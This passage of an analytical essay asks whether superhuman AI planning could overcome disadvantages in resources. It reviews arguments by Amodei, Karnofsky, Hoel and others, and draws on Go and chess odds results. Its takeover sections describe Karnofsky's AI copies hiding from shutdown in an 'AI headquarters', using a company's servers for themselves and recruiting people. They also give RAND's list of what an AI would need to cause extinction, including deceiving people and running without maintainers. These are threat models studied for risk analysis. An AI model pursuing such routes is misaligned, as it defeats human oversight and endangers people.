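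But such explanations would also let human leaders adopt brilliant plans. They would help spread the advantage to everyone with a good adviser, and they are no reason to think brilliant plans are rare. The fully AI firm keeps an edge only if some plans work but can't be explained. Barak and Edelman think such plans have little value in a chaotic world, so their argument about tools relies on their argument about horizons.

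Chess is the most direct counterexample. After Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, he promoted "centaur chess", in which a person and a computer play as a team. Such teams beat the best engines for years. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that Kasparov still defended them in 2017, although the human partner had become useless by about 2013. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that there seem to have been no major centaur tournaments since AlphaZero, presumably because the human players would add nothing. If long-range strategy is like chess, human chief executives with AI advisers may also be a temporary stage.

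### Whether people are already near the limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also computer scientists, compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by Knight Columbia in April 2025. They argue that games like chess give misleading intuitions about superintelligence. Machines lead in chess, they say, because they are fast, and chess rewards long sequences of calculation. Few real tasks need such speed, and where one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool and people keep control of the rest. They also contrast AlphaZero, which learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which needed more than two decades of similar feedback because mistakes on the road are dangerous.

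Their more important claim is about irreducible error, the part of a prediction's error that no skill can remove because the event is partly chance. Suppose an event has a true probability p, and a forecaster says q. If the outcome counts as 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the forecaster's expected squared error is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is irreducible, so skill can shrink only the second. If the true chance is 70 percent and the forecaster says 60 percent, the expected error is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. Knowing the true chance exactly would reduce that error by less than 5 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that trained people are already close to the irreducible error in many areas that matter.

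They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams and especially when they have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest, a condition that narrows the claim a good deal. They criticise persuasion tests in which people merely said whether they believed something, or gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because those people had little or nothing to lose.

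They qualify both predictions. They say it isn't clear how much to allow for well-known but minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting (giving probabilities that don't match how often events happen) and limited patience in persuasion. It is therefore unclear whether a machine that won only by being more patient would count against their predictions. They describe their scenario as the median outcome, attach no probabilities to it, and say they don't know what comes after it.

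The essay also excludes military AI, because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. It therefore covers elections and persuasion but not war, where a decisive strategic advantage would matter most. Even in elections, pollsters may have reached the limit in predicting who will win, given what the campaigns are doing, but a campaign could still improve its chances by doing something else.

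The argument depends mainly on the premise that human performance is close to the limit set by irreducible error. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by forecasters including Scott Alexander, accepts that irreducible error exists but finds no reason to put the limit at the human level. It compares Narayanan and Kapoor's view to concluding that the speed of light must be 25 miles per hour because the fastest person runs at that speed.

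Alexander and his colleagues point out that people would have put the limit on forecasting in a different place in each decade. In 1980 they would have named professional pundits. Tetlock then identified "superforecasters", amateurs who did better than earlier forecasters, and by 2010 a single superforecaster would have seemed the best possible. By 2020 a team of superforecasters would have. Meanwhile the forecasting site Metaculus had found better ways to combine many people's predictions. Early humans faced no particular evolutionary pressure to become perfect forecasters, so it would be a strange coincidence if people had reached the limit just now.

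This history is a good reason to doubt any claim that the current best is the best possible. It doesn't show how much room for improvement is left, because improvements can keep coming but shrink as they approach a limit. Alexander and his colleagues concede that the remaining room in forecasting "may not be very much" and that their opponents chose the example well.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied later in 2025 in a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They say they never meant a fixed number. Better polls can lower the irreducible error, and people can get better at using data, perhaps with the help of AI research. They also object that Alexander argues about biological limits, while their idea of human ability includes the tools people use. They still argue that forecasting, unlike chess, needs little computation, so a well-trained team with simple software can be nearly as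 accurate as possible.

This clarification makes the claim harder to test. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that if the human side always includes the latest AI, every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement for people, so the claim is true by construction. That criticism is fair to the broad version, but the original prediction is narrower. It gives the human team only "simple automated tools", so a contest between that team and an AI working alone could prove it wrong.

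The same essay also disputes that speed explains where machines have pulled ahead. Predictions of protein structure had stalled at about 40 percent accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold raised accuracy to about 90 percent, and more thinking time had not closed that gap for people. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for a few tasks in which machines far outperform people, so one such case doesn't refute them. But if nobody had recognised in advance that protein structure was one of these tasks, people may be wrong about others too. The essay's author believes that evidence already contradicts both predictions.

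The most important revision for conflicts came in May 2026, when Kapoor and Narayanan explained in *AI as Normal Technology* that their arguments about jobs and misuse are separate. AI changes jobs slowly because companies have to build products, reorganise work and follow regulations, but attackers don't need to go through this process. The danger from attackers depends on whether a new capability helps attack or defence more, and on how well society has prepared. People who cite the essay as proof that AI can't change the balance of power quickly are therefore using an argument that Kapoor and Narayanan don't apply to attackers.

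### Contests that nobody could win

In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel supposes that someone has built an AI 100 times smarter than a human at every kind of problem people solve. He still isn't worried, because he thinks that when people fail to find a brilliant solution, it's often because none exists. He thinks people imagine such an AI as the hero of a television series, who always finds a clever escape because the writers put one there.

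Hoel gives the machine a handicap in three games. In chess it gets only its king and pawns against a full set of pieces, and Hoel, who says he isn't a practised player, expects to beat it easily. In *StarCraft*, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies in real time, he thinks great human players would probably win consistently if the AI started 30 seconds late. The AI may think 100 times faster, but its workers and factories don't run any faster. In a game he calls "Conquer the World", a single agent has to defeat every nation. He compares this to starting *StarCraft* with one drone on a map full of enemy bases, and asks how an agent that can't predict next week's weather could win.

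These thought experiments show most clearly that some handicaps are too large for any skill to overcome. Hardly anyone disputes this, and tic-tac-toe with a free mark in the centre shows it too. The point is also compatible with a great deal of strategic slack between evenly matched sides. Hoel's chess handicap removes the queen, both rooks and all the bishops and knights, or 31 of the 39 points that players usually assign to a full set. That handicap is far too large to measure how much material the machine's skill is worth.

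His general claim does conflict with large slack. He argues that intelligence often matters less as strategy games get more complex, because noise grows, data become scarce, and outcomes depend more on numbers and positions. Yudkowsky concludes the opposite, that complexity makes intelligence matter more.

Whether complexity makes skill count for more depends on what the complexity adds. Skill counts for more in chess than in tic-tac-toe because the extra complexity consists of choices. Adding dice would also make a game more complex, but it would reduce the value of skill. Suppose a better planner has an advantage of 1 in each contest, and luck shifts the result by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1. The better planner then wins 84 percent of the time. If the standard deviation is 3, that falls to 63 percent. But if the total of nine such contests decides the outcome,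 and luck is independent in each, it rises back to 84 percent. So luck protects the weaker side mainly when a few large events settle the conflict, or when an early defeat ends it.

A reader of The Intrinsic Perspective gives the best short reply to the question about the weather, writing that intelligence can control chaotic systems that it can't predict. You don't need next week's forecast if your plan works in any weather. This answers Hoel's argument from unpredictability but not his argument from numbers, because such a plan may still fail against a hundred armies.

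The same reader notes that Hoel claims only that nobody can "consistently" conquer the world. Alexander the Great and Genghis Khan came closer than their rivals would have thought possible. The reader grants that both started with vast resources, though this is truer of Alexander, who inherited a strong army, than of Genghis Khan, whose clan abandoned his family when he was a boy. But two conquerors among thousands of ambitious rulers are weak evidence of what skill alone can do, since luck would also produce a few big winners.

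Hoel's argument relies most on the premise that the AI starts alone and with almost nothing. Another reader thinks it more likely that humanity "simply hands over the keys" by letting AI systems make more and more of its decisions. An AI in that position would already control much of the economy and government, so it would not need a brilliant plan to overcome the handicap Hoel assumes.

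## The view that intelligence pays, but only as fast as other things allow

Yudkowsky's trader starts with $1,000 and Hoel's machine with almost nothing, so in both cases intelligence has to make up for missing resources. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei asks how much intelligence adds to the resources a planner already has. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics, meaning the gain from one more unit of something while everything else stays the same. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help much once it has run out of planes. He suggests measuring the "marginal returns to intelligence" by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period.

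The AI Amodei has in mind is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than people, and runs as millions of copies. He doesn't think it would transform the world within seconds or days. He finds it just as implausible that it would add very little, because he can think of hundreds of scientific and social problems that a large group of very smart people could drastically speed up. How much it adds depends on five factors that can hold intelligence back. The examples in the middle column are his, and those in the last column extend his list to conflicts.

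| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | Possible equivalent in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a fixed time | Factories and ships take months or years to build |
| Need for data | Physicists lack the accelerator data to choose between their theories | A government doesn't know what a rival's leaders intend |
| Intrinsic complexity | The paths of three bodies under gravity are hard to predict far ahead | A battle may turn on a chance event |
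| Constraints from humans | Clinical trials have to meet legal requirements | Allies or officers may refuse to go along |
| Physical laws | A chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre | A missile can carry only so much fuel |

Amodei expects these limits to hold intelligence back heavily at first, then weaken as people or AIs find ways around them, though physical laws remain absolute. A clever biologist can't make a mouse age faster, but might find a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish. Particle physicists can build a bigger accelerator. The limits therefore constrain a general who has to fight next week much more than a government planning for ten years.

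The human constraints on Amodei's list apply mainly to a planner that accepts them. He writes that an AI with good values would not want to break laws or harm people, and leaves AIs without such values to his discussion of risks. Someone planning a coup would ignore the law, so legal limits are weaker in a conflict than in medicine, although soldiers could still refuse to follow the plan. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, expects slower peaceful progress than Amodei does because it considers human imperfections and legal and institutional constraints more binding.

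### How to tell whether intelligence is what is missing

Amodei's most detailed case for high returns concerns biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. He gives three reasons. First, a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Second, many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Third, the successful projects often had little money.

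CRISPR is good evidence that experts can overlook a valuable option for decades even when they have the main facts. The other signs are less clear, since a scientist who succeeds once gets a better laboratory and better students, which would also produce repeated success. In war, too, if intelligence is the missing factor, the same commanders should keep winning after allowing for the armies they led, and some successful plans should have been available to earlier commanders who didn't use them.

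### Ten steps, two of them slow

A simple calculation shows how a limiting factor works. Suppose a project has ten equal steps, of which eight are thinking and two are waiting for a physical process, such as a chemical reaction or the delivery of a part. If thinking becomes s times faster and the waiting stays the same, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

speed-up = 10 / (2 + 8/s)

However large s becomes, the two slow physical steps still take just as long, so the project can never run more than five times faster. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law. The table also shows the result if someone speeds up those two steps.

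| Speed of thinking | Physical steps unchanged | Physical steps 2 times faster | Physical steps 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times human | 3.6 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 100 times human | 4.8 | 9.3 | 36 |
| 10,000 times human | 5.0 | 10 | 50 |

If the physical steps don't change, raising thinking speed from 100 times human speed to the 10,000 times that Yudkowsky and Soares expect makes the project only 4 percent faster. Doubling the speed of the physical steps almost doubles the speed of the whole project. So at very high thinking speeds, the dispute between Amodei and his critics is mostly about the physical steps.

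*Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes objections that Amodei gives up on these steps too easily. One contributor doesn't see how anybody could be confident that most of his bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. Another argument is that humanlike robots alone could make real-world experiments at least ten times faster than when an AI has to work through people. This would move a project into the last column of the table, but somebody has to build the robots first, which also involves slow steps. A planner could also save time by running fewer tests, if it can predict their results.

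A fivefold speed-up is still a large advantage in an arms race. If a weapon takes ten years to develop at human speed, a side that needs only two years has it eight years before its rival. The same speed-up is useless in a war that ends within a month, because the two physical steps alone take two years. The calculation also leaves out the quality of planning. A better planner might choose a different weapon that needs only one slow step, and the calculation can't show how often such a choice exists.

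### Strategic advice for states

*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's essay of January 2026, is about the dangers of the same kind of AI, but it doesn't go through his limiting factors for the "virtual Bismarck" that would advise a government. He expects AI to make diplomacy, military strategy, research and economic strategy substantially more effective. He adds that the system could probably develop many other ways of seizing power that he hasn't thought of, which is close to Yudkowsky's argument from plans that people can't list. Amodei repeats that the AI may have to wait for the physical world to respond, but he doesn't say how much this would slow down a general or a foreign minister.

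His discussion of nuclear weapons comes closer to a test. Good planning can't easily outweigh a country's ability to destroy its attacker. Amodei worries that a powerful AI could get around this by finding and striking nuclear submarines, influencing the people who operate the weapons, or attacking the satellites that detect launches. He also suggests that an attacker could take over a country through surveillance and propaganda alone, without any clear moment when a nuclear response would be appropriate. He admits that all of this may be infeasible.

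These ideas depend on planning to different degrees. Finding submarines would require building and deploying sensors across whole oceans. Taking over a country in steps that are each too small to justify nuclear war is much closer to a pure case of strategic slack, because the attacker wins by choosing moves that the opponent can't answer with its best weapon. But neither is likely to be quick, since even propaganda takes time to change what people believe.

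Amodei's main remedy also relies on resources. He calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and he wants democracies to stop selling them to China, which he thinks is several years behind the United States in mass-producing advanced chips. This policy makes sense if the number and quality of an AI's copies depend on hardware that better planning can't quickly replace. He thinks drones, cyberdefence and other countermeasures would work only for a side with comparably powerful AI. A leader might still pull ahead, because each generation of AI can help design the next.

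### Winning by numbers

In his 2022 Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky drops the assumption of superior intelligence. His AI can do roughly what a person can do remotely from a computer, and it is dangerous because its owner can copy it. Developing such a system takes far more computation than running it, so the computers that trained it could then run a very large number of copies.

His calculation uses a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing power human-level AI might need. Karnofsky assumes that it arrives around 2036, that training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that one copy needs 10^14 operations a second. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so

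number of copies running for a year = 10^30 / (10^14 × 3.2 × 10^7) ≈ 300 million

That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more cheaply, which might bring their number into the billions.

The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. Karnofsky assumes a tenth of the computation to run each copy that Cotra does in her central estimate, and using her figure instead gives 30 million copies. He says that her central assumptions taken together would give a higher number than his, because AI would then arrive later and take more computation to train. If AI arrived earlier, with a training run of only 10^27 operations, the same formula would give about 300,000 copies.

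The expected date has moved earlier since 2022. In January 2026 Amodei thought powerful AI could be one or two years away, though it might take much longer. He estimated that millions of copies could run at 10 to 100 times human speed, which matches the size he projected for computer clusters around 2027. Two million such copies would do as much thinking as 20 to 200 million people, so Karnofsky's number still looks reasonable, even though AI may arrive much sooner than he assumed.

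Whether each copy can replace a person is less certain. Amodei reports that METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people about four hours with 50 percent reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least sixteen hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. Both figures are for single tasks, but Karnofsky's copies would have to run a campaign lasting months.

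The number of copies alone also wouldn't solve Amodei's problem of pilots without planes. Three hundred million extra thinkers can't finish the ten-step project more than five times faster, and people can switch off their servers. Most of Karnofsky's appendix is therefore about how the copies would get physical resources. They would first need a place safe from shutdown, which he calls an "AI headquarters". They might recruit people to rent property for them, or appear to work for a company while using its servers for themselves. From there they could build military equipment or take over other people's.

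Karnofsky's scenario does not depend on a strategy that people have missed. He compares the copies to a population that avoids hopeless attacks on its government until it sees a chance to act together, as in ordinary revolutions. His argument therefore survives even if Barak and Edelman are right that intelligence adds little to long-range planning. It also answers their point that people will have AI tools of their own, because in his scenario those tools join the other side.

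The weak point in Karnofsky's argument is coordination. He supposes that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and leaves the reason for other essays. On how the systems would coordinate, he says little except that they could email each other. If systems built by rival companies and governments have different goals, or report one another, what matters is the size of the largest group that acts together, and rivals could hold each other in check. Amodei wants more than such a balance between countries. He hopes that democracies will gain the lead in powerful AI, and warns that autocracies could still repress their own people even if the two sides were evenly matched.

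### Routes to extinction and what they require

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which tests specific plans against physical limits. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to prove it wrong. They asked whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of society as extinction.

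They examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would survive, because the explosions would probably produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs and the fallout could not cover all usable farmland.

Vermeer's team found disease harder to dismiss. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the species could eventually recover from a few thousand. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. But isolated communities would shut themselves off, and the AI would have to find and kill them separately.

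Climate change from carbon dioxide would not be enough either, since people could move towards the poles. But other industrial gases are far more potent, and the team estimated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the plastic people make each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report, in which the team calls this a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of their hypothesis. However, they found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

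In every case the AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people until the plan had succeeded, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Better planning would help most with deception. However good its plan, an AI that still depended on people to run power stations and make repairs would lose that support by killing them.

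RAND could not determine whether the disease scenario is a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out. It noted that an attacker might combine methods, and that the survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next disaster. Vermeer also thinks it plausible that someone will create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. The study covers three known routes, so it provides little evidence about the unknown ones that concern Yudkowsky.

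Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI with control over people would not need to hurry. It could order some people to make weapons and use them on the rest, and would have billions of years to finish. The same objection applies to an argument in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, where one speaker reasons that a superintelligence will arrive before machines can maintain themselves and would therefore die out with civilisation. An AI could avoid this by waiting until robots can do the maintenance.

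The objection assumes that the AI has already won control, which RAND did not study. Control is easier than extinction in some ways, because a ruling AI could keep people alive to run the power stations and would not have to find every isolated village. But it would have to overcome functioning governments and armies. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that catastrophe doesn't require an explicit intention to harm anyone, and can also come from careless organisations or competition to deploy AI. This need not contradict RAND, because they also count irreversible collapse and permanent loss of human power as catastrophes, and neither requires reaching the last survivors.

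## How much disadvantage better play can overcome in games

Matches played at odds show how far better planning can make up for fewer resources, at least in board games. Most of the data come from chess and from Go, where the weaker player places extra stones at the start.

### Two stones in Go

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a board with 361 points, and whoever controls more of it at the end wins. Black moves first, so in an even game White receives about 7.5 points as compensation. With a two-stone handicap, Black places two stones before White's first move, and White receives only half a point. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, estimated Black's advantage at about 18.5 points in an interview with Lantz, who writes the blog Donkeyspace. If both sides then played equally well, Black would control about 190 points and White about 171, so Black would have 11 percent more.

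Before computers played Go well, players said that a top professional would need a three-stone handicap against God, meaning perfect play. Early results with strong programs suggested a larger gap. Seoul Shinmun's *역시 ‘신공지능’! 최강 바둑 인공지능 꺾었다* (2026) reports that KataGo, the strongest open-source program, kept beating professionals in practice games while giving them two stones, and that some lost even with four. According to Morse, FineArt, another strong program, wins about 90 percent of its casual online games against professionals when it gives them two stones. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) notes that some analysts thought the best players might need six.

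In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in an official match with a two-stone handicap. He lost the first game, then won by 4.5 and 11.5 points. Shin had five hours a game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *인간 승리···신진서, AI 카타고에 두 점 접바둑 1패 후 2승 ‘역전 우승’*. Yangcheng Evening News reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) that KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking.

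If Shin had only the 10 percent chance per game that FineArt's record suggests, his chance of winning at least two games out of three would have been 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 percent. So he probably had a better chance than FineArt's usual opponents. Morse considers him the strongest player in history, and he had hours to think, while they get a minute a move. KataGo also has a special mode for handicap games, which Morse believes the operators had turned down. To train this mode, its developers had a version that could examine many future positions play against one that could examine few. The stronger version learned aggressive moves that work only against a weaker opponent. Without this mode, the program chooses moves suited to an opponent as strong as itself.

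Shin had spent months studying KataGo, and in this match he had a better model of it than it had of him. *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, in Korea JoongAng Daily, describes how he followed a known sequence of more than 50 moves without a mistake in the second game, settling a quarter of the board. Morse explains that KataGo overestimated how hard the fight would be for Shin because it has no information that its opponent may have memorised such a sequence. In the third game, Shin gave up a little territory on purpose to keep the position simple. He told The Korea Times that he still couldn't say with confidence that he would beat KataGo consistently with two stones.

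The match gives a rough estimate of the slack in the best human play. Morse thinks a perfect player would gain no more than about 14 points against KataGo, and probably less than 7.5. If Shin and KataGo are about even with an 18.5-point handicap, Shin would need a handicap of 26 to 33 points against a perfect player. Three stones are worth roughly 33 points, so the old saying may have been close. On these figures, the best human player would gain 15 to 20 percent more of the board by playing perfectly. The estimate would rise if KataGo did better at its strongest settings.

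Morse bases his view of KataGo on the fact that the strongest programs can barely beat one another. But programs that learned in similar ways may share mistakes. Husna and Müller (2025) note in *Analysing KataGo* that when researchers solved awari, a simpler board game, they found that two top programs people had thought almost perfect chose a correct move only 82 and 87 percent of the time.

Husna and Müller tested KataGo on Go endgames that another program can solve exactly. In 22 classic puzzles, White can win by half a point with perfect play. With its strong neural network and a short search, KataGo chose a winning move 74 percent of the time. Lengthening the search by up to a thousand times improved the results at first, then made them worse. In one puzzle, KataGo failed to find the only winning move even after more than 200,000 search steps. A tiny loss of territory was enough to lose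 these games, so the mistakes are compatible with Morse's estimate and don't show that a perfect player could give KataGo several stones.

### An amateur against Stockfish

The chess results depend heavily on how the program treats a disadvantage. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes a series of games against Stockfish 14, one of the strongest engines, rated about 3550. The blogger is rated about 1100, which gives a chance of winning of about one in 1.3 million on even terms.

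With Stockfish's queen removed, titotal won nine games out of ten. With both its bishops removed, they split four games. With a rook removed, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to win once. With only a knight removed, titotal lost every game.

The method against Stockfish at queen odds was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. Chess players usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. Without its queen, Stockfish has 30 of the usual 39 points, so its opponent has 30 percent more. If both sides then lose all their bishops and knights, the opponent leads 27 to 18, or by 50 percent. Exchanges also leave the engine fewer pieces for setting traps.

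When Stockfish started without a rook instead of without two bishops, titotal's winning rate fell from about half to 2 percent, even though a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops. The extra rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game, so at first titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on even terms. By the time the rook could join in, the engine had usually won back most of the difference. The value of an advantage therefore depends on how soon its owner can use it. A country with more factories is limited in a similar way if it has no time to convert them to making weapons.

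The Elo formula turns these results into a rating for the handicapped engine. An expected score of 2 percent corresponds to a gap of about 680 points, so Stockfish without a rook played like someone rated about 1780. Without its queen, it played like someone rated about 720. Both ratings are rough because they rely on few games against one amateur, but they show how much a large handicap can weaken even the strongest play.

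### A program that plays for human mistakes

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on DeepMind's AlphaZero, is about as strong as Stockfish in ordinary chess. Its developers have built versions for odds games, and these do far better than an ordinary engine when starting without a piece.

Stockfish compares moves by assuming the opponent will find the best reply. This works very well from an even position. After the loss of a rook, however, every move loses against perfect play. Stockfish can still pick the move that keeps its position least bad, but that may be a quiet move that gives a person no chance to go wrong. A weaker move that sets a difficult trap may score much better against a human opponent.

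The developers trained Leela's odds versions with a model of how people typically play, according to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post on GreaterWrong. These versions can therefore choose moves that people tend to answer badly. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on the chess site Lichess, compares playing such moves to exploiting a predictable opponent in rock-paper-scissors. A contributor to the forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) says Leela picks the trickiest move instead of the strongest one and avoids exchanges unless forced.

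More search can make odds play worse. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that, with Leela's earlier search method, odds play improved with more search only up to a point. Beyond it, the program's choices came to resemble those of the strongest ordinary engines, which are weaker at odds. A longer search can find the refutation of a trap that looked promising in a short one, so the program drops the trap even though a human opponent might never have seen the refutation. A revised search method raised the odds versions' rating against people online by about 150 points.

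VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* gives the scores of three matches at knight odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) gives a fourth, against Aleksandr Lenderman. The rook results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. All the named opponents are grandmasters, and a draw counts as half a point.

| Leela without a | Version | Opponent | Human's time | Leela's score |
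|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Ordinary | David Navara | Rapid and blitz | 3 of 10 |
| Knight | Odds | Awonder Liang | Rapid and blitz | 9.5 of 14 |
| Knight | Odds | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 15 of 18 |
| Knight | Odds | Joel Benjamin | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 3.5 of 8 |
| Rook | Odds | Players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22 of 31 (18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses) |
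| Rook | Odds | Grandmasters in the world top 50, average 2714 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 44.5 of 59 (39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses) |

The first two rows suggest how much a model of the opponent helps. By the Elo formula, scoring 30 percent means playing about 150 points below the opponent, and scoring 68 percent means playing about 130 above. Switching to a version made for odds games therefore gained roughly 280 points, though the comparison is rough because the opponents differed and each match was short.

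The Jerusalem event, on 29 November 2025, was the strictest test at rook odds. The players met at a club, which made cheating difficult, and competed for prize money. Leela ran on home computers, one of which played up to twelve games at once. Leela's performance rating, the rating at which its results against those opponents would be expected, was 2321. Against titled players it was 2417, about the level of an international master, one rank below grandmaster. These figures may be too low because many of the players were between 12 and 23, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise.

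Leela mostly won through long tactical complications in which people eventually overlooked something. The organisers measured each player's accuracy by how closely their moves matched an engine's choices. A rook is normally a decisive advantage between masters, but nobody beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy below 97 percent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 percent.

People also did much better with more thinking time. Against the top grandmasters in blitz, Leela's performance rating without a rook was 2909, compared with 2321 in Jerusalem. Leela Chess Zero concludes that at rook odds people play about 600 points better with 90 minutes than with three. Benjamin, 60 and well past his peak, narrowly beat Leela at knight odds when he had an hour. The project now estimates that in slow games Leela would be evenly matched without a rook against a player rated about 2400, and without a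 knight against one rated about 2600.

These results come from the program's developers, though anyone can replay the Jerusalem games on Lichess. Casual online games are less reliable evidence. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning tend to stop or choose a smaller handicap for the machine, while those who keep losing continue. Leela also moves quickly, and its opponents tend to copy its pace and play worse than usual.

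The slack in odds chess lies mostly in the human player's mistakes. Without a rook, Leela would lose to perfect play, so its entire 71 percent score in Jerusalem comes from exploiting errors, the second bracket of the slack formula. Some of that slack probably remains, because Leela uses a model of people in general. According to the GreaterWrong post, a program could study one person's past games and learn that person's likely mistakes.

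There is still a limit to the disadvantage that better play can overcome. One reader of that post, who had played only about fifteen ordinary chess games, beat Leela after roughly nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. Most of Leela's traps need several pieces working together, and once the beginner had traded off some of the remaining pieces, Leela had few moves left that could cause problems.

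### What a piece is worth

Material is hard to convert into rating points. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the EA Forum, counts a pawn as about 200 points. It therefore estimates that AlphaZero without its queen would play at about 1500, and that a grandmaster rated 2500 should reliably beat it. Measured results fall on both sides of 1500. Stockfish without its queen played at about 720 against titotal, while Leela's developers say that a person needs nearly the strength of an international master to break even with their queen-odds version in blitz. The blitz result partly reflects the short time limit, and a grandmaster with plenty of time would probably still win. But a fixed rating value for each piece cannot predict both results.

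In chess, an extra piece is worth more rating points to stronger players. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that a knight is worth about 1,000 points to an international master. A player rated 1800 can start without a knight and have a roughly even game against one rated about 1400, and a player rated 1100 can do the same against one rated about 900. Kaufman thinks an extra knight is worth perhaps 50 points among eight-year-olds, because both players keep losing pieces by accident.

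In a 2022 preprint, *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level*, Hintze found that removing a piece lowered the ratings of versions of Stockfish 11 that looked only a few moves ahead far more than those of versions that looked furthest ahead. He had the engine play against itself, looking from 1 to 20 moves ahead, with 21 material settings that ranged from a full set to the loss of the queen, a bishop and a knight. Each of the 420 combinations played every other 18 times. Hintze suggests that the difference comes partly from how Elo ratings behave at the extremes, and that the versions that look further ahead draw more games.

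Kaufman's rule and Hintze's result may both be right about their own players. An engine that looks one move ahead still judges material consistently and doesn't forget about a piece as a beginner does, so it keeps using an extra knight that a weak human might waste. If both are right, the value of resources depends on how reliably a player uses them as well as on how deeply the player thinks. Hintze warns that converting his results into ordinary ratings took a lot of curve fitting, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

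### Many small errors or one hidden trick

According to the EA Forum post, AlphaZero did what good human players do, but more effectively and consistently. It rediscovered openings that people had played for hundreds of years, and experts can explain most of its moves. The post reports no secret shortcut to victory and no attack that nobody could defend against.

Morse describes Go in much the same way. KataGo occasionally profits from an obvious mistake, but it gains mostly from a long series of errors that people hardly notice, each worth a few tenths of a point. He also thinks that Shin could calculate sequences of moves at least as well as KataGo did in their match, but that KataGo was better at judging which of several good positions was best. This is one teacher's opinion, and KataGo had only 20 seconds a move. Still, his account counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that machines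 win such games because they calculate faster.

If superhuman skill usually consists of many small improvements, a planner needs many decisions to turn it into a large advantage. Each player makes over a hundred moves in an even game of Go, but a short war may contain only a few important choices, which leaves less room for small gains to add up. Yudkowsky's argument is instead about a single plan that nobody has thought of. Games provide one striking example of such a plan, which was used to beat KataGo.

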